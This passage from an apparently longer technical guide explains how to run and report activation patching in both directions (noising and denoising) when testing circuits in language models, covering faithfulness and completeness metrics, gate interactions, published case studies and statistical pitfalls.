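| Noise the circuit | clean | the circuit, with corrupted values | behaviour disappears | The rest of the model can't maintain the behaviour without the circuit |
| Denoise the circuit | corrupted | the circuit, with clean values | behaviour returns | The circuit's clean values are enough to restore the behaviour |
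| Denoise the outside | corrupted | everything outside the circuit, with clean values | behaviour stays absent | Clean values everywhere else can't make up for a corrupted circuit |

Noising the outside and denoising the circuit both test sufficiency. Noising the circuit and denoising the outside both test necessity.

### Why noising the outside is the harder test of sufficiency

When an experimenter noises everything outside the circuit, the circuit computes its own values from the clean prompt while receiving corrupted values from every other component. Denoising the circuit instead copies in its values from the clean run, in which every other component was also clean.

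In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, denoising neuron L1N42 alone restores "Prize". But if the circuit contains only that neuron, noising everything else makes head L0H0 supply a random word, so the neuron doesn't detect the phrase. The circuit passes only if it also includes the head.

The same thing happens at the other end of the route, where L0H0 alone passes the denoising test when the corrupted prompt is "X Peace", because the neuron can still respond. Noising everything outside L0H0 holds the neuron at its corrupted value, so the model no longer outputs "Prize". A circuit can therefore pass the denoising test with only a cross-section of the route, but it must contain a complete route from input to output to pass when everything outside it is noised.

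There can be exceptions, for example if a component outside the circuit lowers the right answer's logit whenever other components raise it. That component can respond when the experimenter denoises the circuit, but not when they noise the components outside it.

The necessity tests differ in a similar way. Noising L0H0 removes "Prize", which suggests that the head is necessary. But denoising everything outside L0H0 restores the neuron's clean value, which brings "Prize" back. A circuit passes this second test only if it includes enough of the route that no component outside it already carries the answer.

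### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers usually define faithfulness by noising the outside. *Slaying the Hydra* expresses it as a share:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{Y_{\text{outside noised}} - Y_{\text{all noised}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{all noised}}}$$

Here "all noised" means the clean prompt with every candidate component corrupted. A value of 1 means the circuit alone scores as high as the full model, and 0 means it scores no higher than the all-noised run.

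Other papers report the distance from the full model, so 0 is the best possible result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use $Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{outside noised}}$, the effect of noising everything outside the circuit. Chen, Yang and colleagues use the KL divergence between the two outputs, along with task accuracy.

Completeness has two definitions. The original one, which Chen, Yang and colleagues trace to the IOI study, requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike under any knockout. For every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, the distance

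$$d(C \setminus K,\; G \setminus K)$$

should be small, where $G$ is the full model and $\setminus K$ means that the experimenter corrupts $K$. Researchers can only test a sample of these subsets, and later authors considered such samples unreliable. They noise the whole circuit instead and measure how far the behaviour falls. A large distance $d(G \setminus C,\, G)$ then counts as evidence of completeness.

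The newer test requires much less computation, but it can miss a missing component that the original would detect. Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed an OR gate $B$, and a proposed circuit contains $A_1$ and $B$ but not $A_2$. Noising the whole circuit corrupts $B$ directly, so the behaviour disappears and the circuit looks complete. The original test includes the case $K = \{A_1\}$. Corrupting $A_1$ switches $B$ off in the isolated circuit but not in the full model, where $A_2$ keeps it on. This difference shows that the proposed circuit is missing $A_2$.

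### The smallest faithful set and the smallest complete set

A circuit can be faithful without being complete, and Chen, Yang and colleagues use their gates to work out which edges each property requires. According to their Corollary 2:

- The smallest set with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate.
- The smallest set with the best possible completeness contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each AND gate.

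Adding a second clean sender to an OR gate doesn't improve faithfulness, because one is enough to keep the gate on. Completeness likewise doesn't improve when a second sender to an AND gate is corrupted, since one corrupted sender already switches the gate off.

They illustrate this with the mixed circuit $B_1 = A_1 \wedge A_2$, $B_2 = A_3 \vee A_4$ and $C = B_1 + B_2$. It has six edges, and the output is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Working through two of the tests gives:

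| Circuit | Edge left out | Output with the outside noised | Output with the outside denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest faithful set | $A_4 \to B_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest complete set | $A_2 \to B_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| All six edges | none | 2 | 0 |

The faithful set reproduces the full output, but when it is corrupted and $A_4$ has its clean value, half the output is still restored. When the complete set is corrupted, clean values outside it restore none of the output, but the set produces only half the output by itself. A circuit must include all six edges to pass both tests.

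The table tests completeness by denoising everything outside the circuit, because noising the circuit gives a different answer here. Corrupting just $B_1 \to C$ and $B_2 \to C$ takes the output to 0, so a set of only these two edges would pass the noising test, although it includes none of the $A$ components. The completeness half of Corollary 2 holds for noising the circuit only when each gate feeds the output directly, which Chen, Yang and colleagues assume for this part of their analysis. The two tests are equivalent for a single gate of that kind, but in a deep network the noising test is much easier to pass.

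A faithful set is enough to explain how the model can reach the answer, but a researcher who wants to switch the behaviour off needs the complete set, because any OR edge outside the circuit could keep the behaviour going.

### Why corrupting every head can do less damage than corrupting the circuit

Noising the IOI circuit's 26 heads costs GPT-2 small more (4.75) than noising all 144 heads (3.68). Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this by treating the circuit and the other 118 heads as two large components. Noising the other heads alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. If the two effects simply added, noising everything would cost 6.19. The shortfall is the cross-interaction:

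$$X = 3.68 - 4.75 - 1.44 \approx -2.52$$

(The small discrepancy comes from rounding.)

The cross-interaction is the change in the other heads' noising effect once the circuit is corrupted. That effect falls from 1.44 to −1.08, so the cross-interaction is $-1.08 - 1.44 = -2.52$.

On the normalised scale, these figures give the published circuit a faithfulness of $(3.68 - 1.44)/3.68$, or about 61%. Noising the circuit removes $4.75/3.68$, or about 129%, of what noising every head removes. More than a third of the effect depends on heads outside the circuit, so it would be wrong to conclude from the second figure alone that those heads don't matter.

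Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues had already found the same pattern for edges, where knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out the IOI circuit.

### Copying circuits that pass both tests but differ from each other

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested the same sets of edges for sufficiency, by noising everything outside the circuit, and for necessity, by noising the circuit itself. In the task, the model should copy from earlier in the prompt, predicting "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

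In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy when the researchers noised everything outside it. When they noised the circuit instead, accuracy fell to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases. In the other six, it was at most 0.44%, or one correct answer out of 225. In the largest model, the circuits contained only about 2.8% of the edges.

These results show that each circuit includes something the model needs, but they don't show that the circuit is the only one or that every edge in it is necessary. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from separate runs on the same frequency band shared on average only 39% of their combined edges, yet circuits from every run passed both tests. A core of edges that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. Noising any of the circuits corrupts much of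 this core, which probably explains why accuracy always collapses.

Accuracy is also a lenient measure of necessity. The model's prediction can be any token in its vocabulary, so random guessing would also score close to 0%. A noised run could still raise the correct token's logit considerably without making it the top prediction.

The study also shows that a circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which edges count as outside it. For its main results, it keeps only the edges that ACDC selected. Many other studies keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, so information can travel along connections that the circuit doesn't include. Switching to this looser rule raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

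### A grammatical circuit followed through training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Their sentence pairs differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "The key to the cabinet" (followed by "is") and "The keys to the cabinet" (followed by "are"). The score is the difference in log probability between the two verbs.

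To test necessity, they replaced the circuit's activations with their averages and measured how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared. To test sufficiency, they ran the model on one sentence with the circuit's activations taken from the other, and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb. This amounts to denoising the circuit, with the second sentence as the clean prompt. They chose this over noising everything outside the circuit because that outside is hard to define, especially when testing a single component.

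The circuit for the fully trained Pythia-1B has just one attention head and 18 neurons. The full model scores the right verb 3.48 higher than the wrong one. Averaging out the circuit lowers this gap to 0.76, so the circuit is 78% necessary. Swapping the other sentence's values into the circuit moves the gap to −2.29, against −3.48 when the whole sentence changes, so the circuit is 83% sufficient. On 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, the circuit was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient.

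The head alone scores 67% and 68%. Ten of the neurons come before the head and help represent whether the subject is plural, but the head's saved activation already includes their effect. The sufficiency result therefore can't show whether those ten neurons could still give the head the right information if the other neurons at the subject were corrupted.

The two percentages also use different scales. A patch that made the two verbs equally likely would score 100% on necessity but only 50% on sufficiency. Yao and colleagues used 50% as the cut-off for both measures when they counted neurons across training, so a set of neurons could pass without making the other verb more likely than the original.

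By that count, the circuit kept changing after the behaviour had settled. Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% of pairs after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. In most of the models, the number of neurons needed at the subject also fell. A finding that a head is necessary or sufficient can therefore stop being true later in training, even if accuracy hardly changes.

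### Animacy circuits and their necessary cores

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit that determines whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as "storm". The score is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns. They used only the pairs that the model already got right, a little under half of them.

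They ranked edges with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, then kept the smallest circuit they found for each model with at least 85% faithfulness. Qwen's circuit contained 1.74% of the edges, while the others contained between 7% and 13%. Random circuits of the same size recovered almost nothing.

For necessity, they noised the highest-ranked edges in small groups instead of the whole circuit. Twenty edges were enough to remove nearly all of the behaviour. As a control, they also noised other groups of 20 from the edges ranked 21st to 200th:

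| Model | Behaviour left after noising the top 20 edges | Behaviour left after noising the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 58.3% |

The sufficiency and necessity claims therefore apply to sets of very different sizes. The sufficient circuits have between about 1,300 and 17,000 edges, but the necessity test covers only 20 of those edges, so it provides little evidence about whether the model needs the rest.

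Some of those 20 edges may also be necessary for an unsurprising reason. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-scoring in every model. Giving that connection its value from the corrupted prompt is close to changing the verb in the sentence, so we expect the preference to disappear. This confirms that the preference depends on the verb, but it doesn't locate the part of the model that determines what kind of noun should follow.

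Punzo and colleagues also searched for a backup by removing the whole circuit and rerunning the search on the remaining edges. The best replacement recovered less than 0.05% of the behaviour in every model. When they removed only the top 20 edges, the best replacement recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%. They note that a backup spread over many more edges could still exist.

It is slightly unclear which sufficiency test they ran. Their formula describes denoising the circuit by giving its edges saved values from the clean run. But if the replacement circuits had received saved clean values, their later edges would already have carried the effect of the missing 20, and we would expect these circuits to recover much more. The near-zero results fit better with circuits that had to compute their own values.

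The circuits are sufficient only for certain kinds of prompt. When both the sentences and the type of noun changed, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%, while the full models still scored between 84% and 94%.

### Necessary for the task, or for every task

Noising or deleting a circuit may remove a behaviour because the circuit contains components that the model uses for nearly everything. Yao and colleagues, for example, left the first MLP layer out of their analysis because ablating it at the subject damaged the model's behaviour in general.

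*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how common the problem is. Li and Subramani built circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of the attention heads and MLP layers that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then set each circuit's outputs to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task and on the other five.

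For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, so the circuit passed the usual test of necessity. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The average difference was only 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 for those found with a second method, relevance patching. A comparison with random components can't detect this, because removing widely used components does more damage than removing random ones whatever the task.

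The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, the difference between removing a task's own circuit and removing another's rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. These circuits were more specific to their tasks, but they covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example, so they explain little about how the model does the task in general.

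Li and Subramani removed components by setting them to zero, although they reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. Patching in a corrupted value from a closely matched prompt should do less general damage, because that value is the component's normal output on a slightly different input. But a matched prompt doesn't guarantee that the component serves only one task.

*Slaying the Hydra* therefore scores circuits on both the damage to their own task and the damage to others. The first score, kill, is the noising effect of the circuit as a share of the noising effect of all candidate components:

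$$\text{kill} = \frac{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{circuit noised}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{all noised}}}$$

The second score, net, subtracts the average damage from noising the same components on a set $\mathcal{T}$ of other tasks:

$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \max(0, \text{kill}_j)$$

Suppose noising a circuit removes 90% of the behaviour on its own task and an average of 80% on the others. Its kill is 0.9, but its net is only 0.1. The cap at 1 means a circuit gets no extra credit when noising it does more damage than noising every component, as happens with the IOI circuit. The floor at 0 prevents an improvement on one task from cancelling damage to another.

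Net depends on the choice of other tasks. The comparison in *Slaying the Hydra* includes IOI and a simple induction task, and the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains induction heads. Damage to the induction task could therefore come from a mechanism the two tasks share rather than a mistake in the circuit.

### JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution

The researchers used these scores to compare JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) on five tasks in each of three models. JuntaLearner learns by noising the circuit, while MAttr learns by noising what is outside it. Each score below is an average over circuits of many sizes on a logarithmic scale. This gives small circuits more weight, because going from one head to two counts about as much as going from ten to twenty.

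| Method | Kill: mean (worst) | Faithfulness: mean (worst) | Net: mean (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.65 (0.38) | 0.59 (0.32) | 0.48 (0.21) |
| MAttr | 0.55 (0.24) | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.36 (−0.03) |
| EAP-IG, keeping the sign | 0.51 (−0.03) | 0.48 (0.07) | 0.29 (−0.10) |

"Worst" is the lowest score among the 15 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner and MAttr are almost equal on average faithfulness, and MAttr has the better worst case. JuntaLearner is clearly ahead on kill and net. In at least one combination, MAttr's net is negative, which means noising its circuits did more damage to the other tasks than to the intended one.

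EAP-IG is the clearest example of how a large removal effect can mislead. In Qwen3-1.7B, it matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net was negative on three. Its top-ranked heads also recurred across tasks much more than those from exact noising.

The comparison slightly favours JuntaLearner, because the researchers chose its default settings for each model by median score on these same tasks. In a second comparison, on the public Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), they avoided this by running JuntaLearner once without tuning. Over 12 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner again did better on kill and net.

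The faithfulness result on MIB depended on how the researchers summarised it. MAttr's circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes, so they scored higher on the logarithmic average. But they often overshot, giving the right answer a larger lead than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer. One of the benchmark's measures rewards overshooting, and MAttr did better on it. Another penalises any departure from the full model, and JuntaLearner's total on that measure over the 12 combinations was 9.1, against 1.0 for MAttr. Overshooting should count against a circuit if the claim is that it reproduces what the model does.

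## How to run and report both directions

Testing the same components in both directions takes six steps:

1. Choose the prompt pairs, and write down what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts and what stays the same.
2. Run the model on both prompts of each pair. Save the activation of every component under test, and record the clean and corrupted scores.
3. For each component, do one noised run and one denoised run.
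4. Keep all four scores for every component and every pair, along with the two logits behind each score.
5. Compute $N$, $D$ and $I$ for each pair, then average them over the pairs and give an interval.
6. Patch suspected groups of components together.

For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ slightly, which helps narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. They also suggest recording the results in one large table, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each metric, since computing an extra metric takes very little work once the model has run.

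For the intervals in step 5, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use

$$\bar{I} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_I}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{I}$ is the average interaction, $s_I$ is its standard deviation across prompt pairs and $n$ is the number of pairs. They do the same for $N$ and $D$.

The interval for $I$ has to be computed from the values of $I$ on each pair, because $N$ and $D$ are often correlated across pairs. In GPT-2 small, the negative name mover L11H10 has an $N$ of −0.828 ± 0.039 and a $D$ of −0.849 ± 0.040. Combining those intervals as if they were independent would give an $I$ of 0.021 ± 0.056, an interval that includes zero. Computing $I$ on each pair instead gives 0.021 ± 0.006, so the interaction is small but clearly present.

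The number of pairs matters too. The backup head L10H2 has a $D$ of 0.126 ± 0.031 over 1,000 pairs. With 50 pairs and the same spread, the interval would be about ±0.14 and would include zero.

Several outputs from one prompt pair don't count as several pairs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patches activations at the last word of a line of verse and checks how the next line rhymes. It computes intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompt pairs instead of single outputs. In Qwen3 4B, the largest effect was 0.48, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.72. The interval is wide because the experiment had only five pairs, with 20 samples each.

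Controls can run in the same batch. The simplest is to overwrite a component with its own saved value from the same prompt, which should change nothing unless the code has a bug. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit and, separately, patches the circuit's heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens. The paper attributes an effect to the circuit only if the original patch beats both of these controls.

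A control can reveal another explanation for a patch's effect. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and copied a head's activation from a prompt about adding times into a prompt about subtracting them. This raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, which suggested that the head carried the instruction to add. But in the control, an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the patch had probably transferred general context rather than the operation.

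### What it costs

Both directions use the same two unpatched runs, so a second sweep slightly less than doubles the cost. These are the counts for each prompt pair, with $m$ components and $k$ suspects:

| Experiment | Forward passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | $m + 2$ | 146 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small |
| Both directions | $2m + 2$ | 290 for the same heads |
| Every pair of suspects, both directions | $k(k-1)$ more | 90 for ten heads |
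| Gradient estimates, both directions | 2, plus 2 backward passes | the same for any number of heads |

Running both directions on GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompt pairs takes 290,000 forward passes. That is manageable for a small model but not for a very large one, so *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses gradient estimates.

A reasonable compromise is to estimate both effects from gradients, then run exact patching only on the components that score highly on either. This will still miss components that have no effect in either direction when patched alone.

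Heimersheim and Nanda suggest another way to save runs: patching large pieces such as the residual stream first and smaller ones later. Patching a large piece can hide components inside it whose effects cancel. For example, layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both a name mover head and a negative name mover head.

### Reading the four combinations

Each combination of high and low effects fits more than one structure, so it takes a further test to choose between them.

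| $N$ | $D$ | Structures that fit | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | An additive contribution; a link in a chain | Noise the component and a suspected partner together. Additive losses sum, while in a chain the joint loss is smaller than the sum. |
| High | Low | Half of an AND; a corrupted value that inserts rival information; an effect on answers that the score leaves out | Restore the component and a suspected partner together, which brings the behaviour back if they form an AND. Replace the component with its best constant, which does much less damage if rival information was the cause. Check the other logits. |
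| Low | High | Half of an OR; a primary component with a backup | Noise the component and a suspected partner together, which costs more than the separate losses in both cases. Then noise the component with the partner held at its clean-run value, which reveals a loss only if the partner is a backup. |
| Low | Low | No role; a dormant backup; a gate that responds only to several changes at once; a component that tracks something both prompts share | Remove the components already found and test again. Patch sets of components. Change the prompt pair. |

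Low values in both directions mean that switching the component alone between its clean and corrupted activations made little difference on these prompts, but the component may still be involved.

As with gate labels, a cut-off between "high" and "low" can exaggerate a small difference, so the report should still include $I$ and its interval. The table also assumes that neither effect is clearly negative, so it doesn't cover the negative name movers, for which both effects are.

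### A sample report with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher tests three attention heads on 200 prompt pairs. All the numbers here are invented. The average score is 3.6 on the clean prompts and −0.4 on the corrupted ones, so $T = 4.0$.

| Head | Noised score | Denoised score | $N$ | $D$ | $I$ | $N/T$ | $D/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.2 | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 80% | 5% |
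| B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 2.8 ± 0.2 | −2.6 ± 0.2 | 5% | 70% |
| C | 3.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.2 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The researcher then noises B and C together, and the score falls by 2.9, to 0.7. The separate losses add up to only 0.3, so the cross-interaction is 2.6.

| Head | A sentence the results support | A sentence they don't support |
|---|---|---|
| A | On these prompts, corrupting head A alone removes 80% of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. | Head A produces 80% of the answer. |
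| B | Restoring head B alone in the corrupted run recovers 70% of the gap. | The model doesn't use head B on clean prompts, because it can do without it. |
| C | Patching head C alone has no clear effect in either direction, but corrupting it along with head B costs far more than the separate losses. | Head C has no role in the task. |

The sentence about A's share fails because denoising would give a share of 5%. The sentence about B fails because C seems to compensate for B. Without the joint patch, the researcher would probably have dropped C.

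The text around such a table should state how the corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones, which activation the researcher replaced and at which token positions, which two answers the score compares, and how many prompt pairs the researcher dropped and why.

### How recent papers present both directions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide the fullest published example for single components. Their table of the IOI circuit's heads reports every $D$, $N$ and $I$ with a 95% interval. They also plot $N$ against $D$ with one point per head, coloured by group. Heads with no interaction lie on the diagonal, so a reader can see which groups a single sweep would miss.

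*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) defines both scores for single heads but mainly reports them together for sets of heads. The models work through logic problems step by step, choosing a premise, deciding whether to stop choosing premises, and choosing a rule. Nguyen et al. rank the heads by $D/T$ alone, then plot both scores on new prompts as they add more of the top-ranked heads to the set.

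This works well for heads acting at the position where the model makes each choice. The top 30 (about 3% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B) restored nearly all of the gap for choosing premises and rules, and roughly 60% to 85% for deciding when to stop. Most heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt contributed much less in both directions. The researchers suggest that reading is redundant, with backup heads making up for any loss.

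A simple OR would not produce that result, because restoring one reading head would be enough. Low scores in both directions fit better with a process that needs several heads at once, or with many small contributions. Ranking heads by $D$ may also be partly responsible, because a head with a high $N$ and a $D$ near zero, like the induction head L5H5 in the IOI circuit, would never reach the top of the list.

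In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report both denoising and ablation results for a model that predicts values in tables. The model has three heads in each of its 18 layers. On one task, restoring Head 2 had its largest effect at layer 6, but ablating it had its largest effect at layer 0. They conclude that the layer where the head is most necessary differs from the layer where it is most restorable. However, heads with the same number in different layers are separate components, so the two peaks don't give an $N$ and a $D$ for the same component. They also used ablation instead of a noising run that matches the denoising run, so we can't calculate $I$ from these figures.

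### Normalised scores that mislead

Dividing by a small $T$ can let a few prompt pairs dominate an average. Suppose nine pairs have $T = 4.0$ and $D = 0.4$, and a tenth has $T = 0.1$ and $D = 0.3$. The average of the ten ratios is 39%, because the last pair counts as a 300% recovery. Dividing the average $D$ by the average $T$ gives 11%. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping every pair with $T$ below 0.5. This is sensible, but the results then cover only prompts that the corruption clearly affected, so readers need to know how many pairs remain.

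Normalised scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, and it isn't safe to clip them or take their absolute values. On their second task, Gupta and colleagues found recoveries of −25.5% for Head 1 at layer 17 and −18.5% for Head 2 at layer 13, meaning that the clean activations moved the prediction further from the clean result. Taking absolute values would rank both heads above Head 0 at layer 5, which had the highest positive recovery, 13.2%.

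Comparing percentages from different papers is risky even when both call the method activation patching, because the term can refer to either direction. *HydraHead* (2026) defines it as noising, while *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) defines it as denoising. The two directions can give very different results on the same prompts in the same model. For example, the effect of the name mover head L9H9, as a share of the drop from corrupting every head, is about 70% under denoising and 8% under noising.

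Scales differ as well. The necessity score that Nguyen and colleagues use is

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{Y_{\text{noised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{T} = 1 - \frac{N}{T}$$

so a lower score means a more necessary component. A head that scores 0.3 on both their sufficiency and necessity measures has $D/T = 30\%$ but $N/T = 70\%$.

"Restoring" a component doesn't always mean denoising. Quirke set heads to zero, then restored their clean activations at some token positions in the same prompt. For one head, restoring only the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. This fraction isn't a $D$, because the rest of the prompt was not corrupted.

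### Averages that hide an interaction

Suppose a head is half of an AND on 500 prompt pairs, with $N = 4$ and $D = 0$, and half of an OR on another 500, with $N = 0$ and $D = 4$. The averages are $N = 2$, $D = 2$ and $I = 0$, the same as for a head that adds 2 on every pair. The 95% interval for $I$ is only about ±0.25, which makes the zero look reliable. The problem is visible in the standard deviation of $I$, which is 4, and in a histogram, which would show two separate groups. The researcher can then look for what distinguishes the groups, such as the sentence template, and check the explanation on new pairs.

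This cancellation happens automatically in a dataset that includes every pair in both orders, provided the score always favours the clean answer. Exchanging the clean and corrupted prompts then swaps $N$ and $D$, so the average $I$ is exactly zero for every component in any network.

Swapping two randomly chosen names in an IOI prompt has almost the same effect, because the corrupted prompt could just as easily have been a clean one. As the number of pairs grows, the average $N$ and the average $D$ for each head must converge. This, along with the similarity of the prompts, may explain why Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two rankings agreed so closely when names were swapped.

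Averaging the absolute value of $I$ avoids the cancellation. If the two prompts differ in a meaningful way, the researcher can also use the same kind as the clean prompt every time, such as the singular sentence in a study of subject–verb agreement.

### If only one direction is possible

For exploration, the choice between noising and denoising depends on what the researcher wants to find. The documentation of *reward-lens* recommends noising to learn "which components must be intact" and denoising to learn "which components alone flip the call", meaning the reward model's preference between two responses. Heimersheim and Nanda favour noising for AND-like structures and denoising for OR-like ones, but someone exploring a new behaviour rarely knows which structure to expect.

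If you run only one direction, noising seems better for listing the components a behaviour depends on, at least when the prompts differ a lot. On the IOI task with three new names, it recovered more of the published circuit than denoising did. Denoising with prompts that differ only slightly is better for tracing where the model holds a particular piece of information.

Trying a second kind of corruption can sometimes reveal components that patching in a single direction missed. Zhang and Nanda used only denoising in their 2023 study and left the comparison with noising to later work. When they changed the second mention of the repeated name in IOI prompts and used logit difference as the metric, they detected just one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the first mention and the other name, almost every version of their method detected all three. They recommend trying several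 choices of tokens to corrupt.

They also recommend patching single layers first and moving to groups of layers only when the single-layer effects are small. If a second sweep is feasible, Mueller's rule of keeping any component with an effect in either direction suits exploration, where a false lead requires only a follow-up test.

To confirm a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising everything outside it, on a wide range of prompts, and checking that the behaviour survives. For a single component, the direction depends on the claim being made. Noising tests whether the model needs a head, and denoising tests whether that head is enough to restore the answer. One result can't replace the other, so a researcher who runs only one direction should name it and leave the other effect blank.
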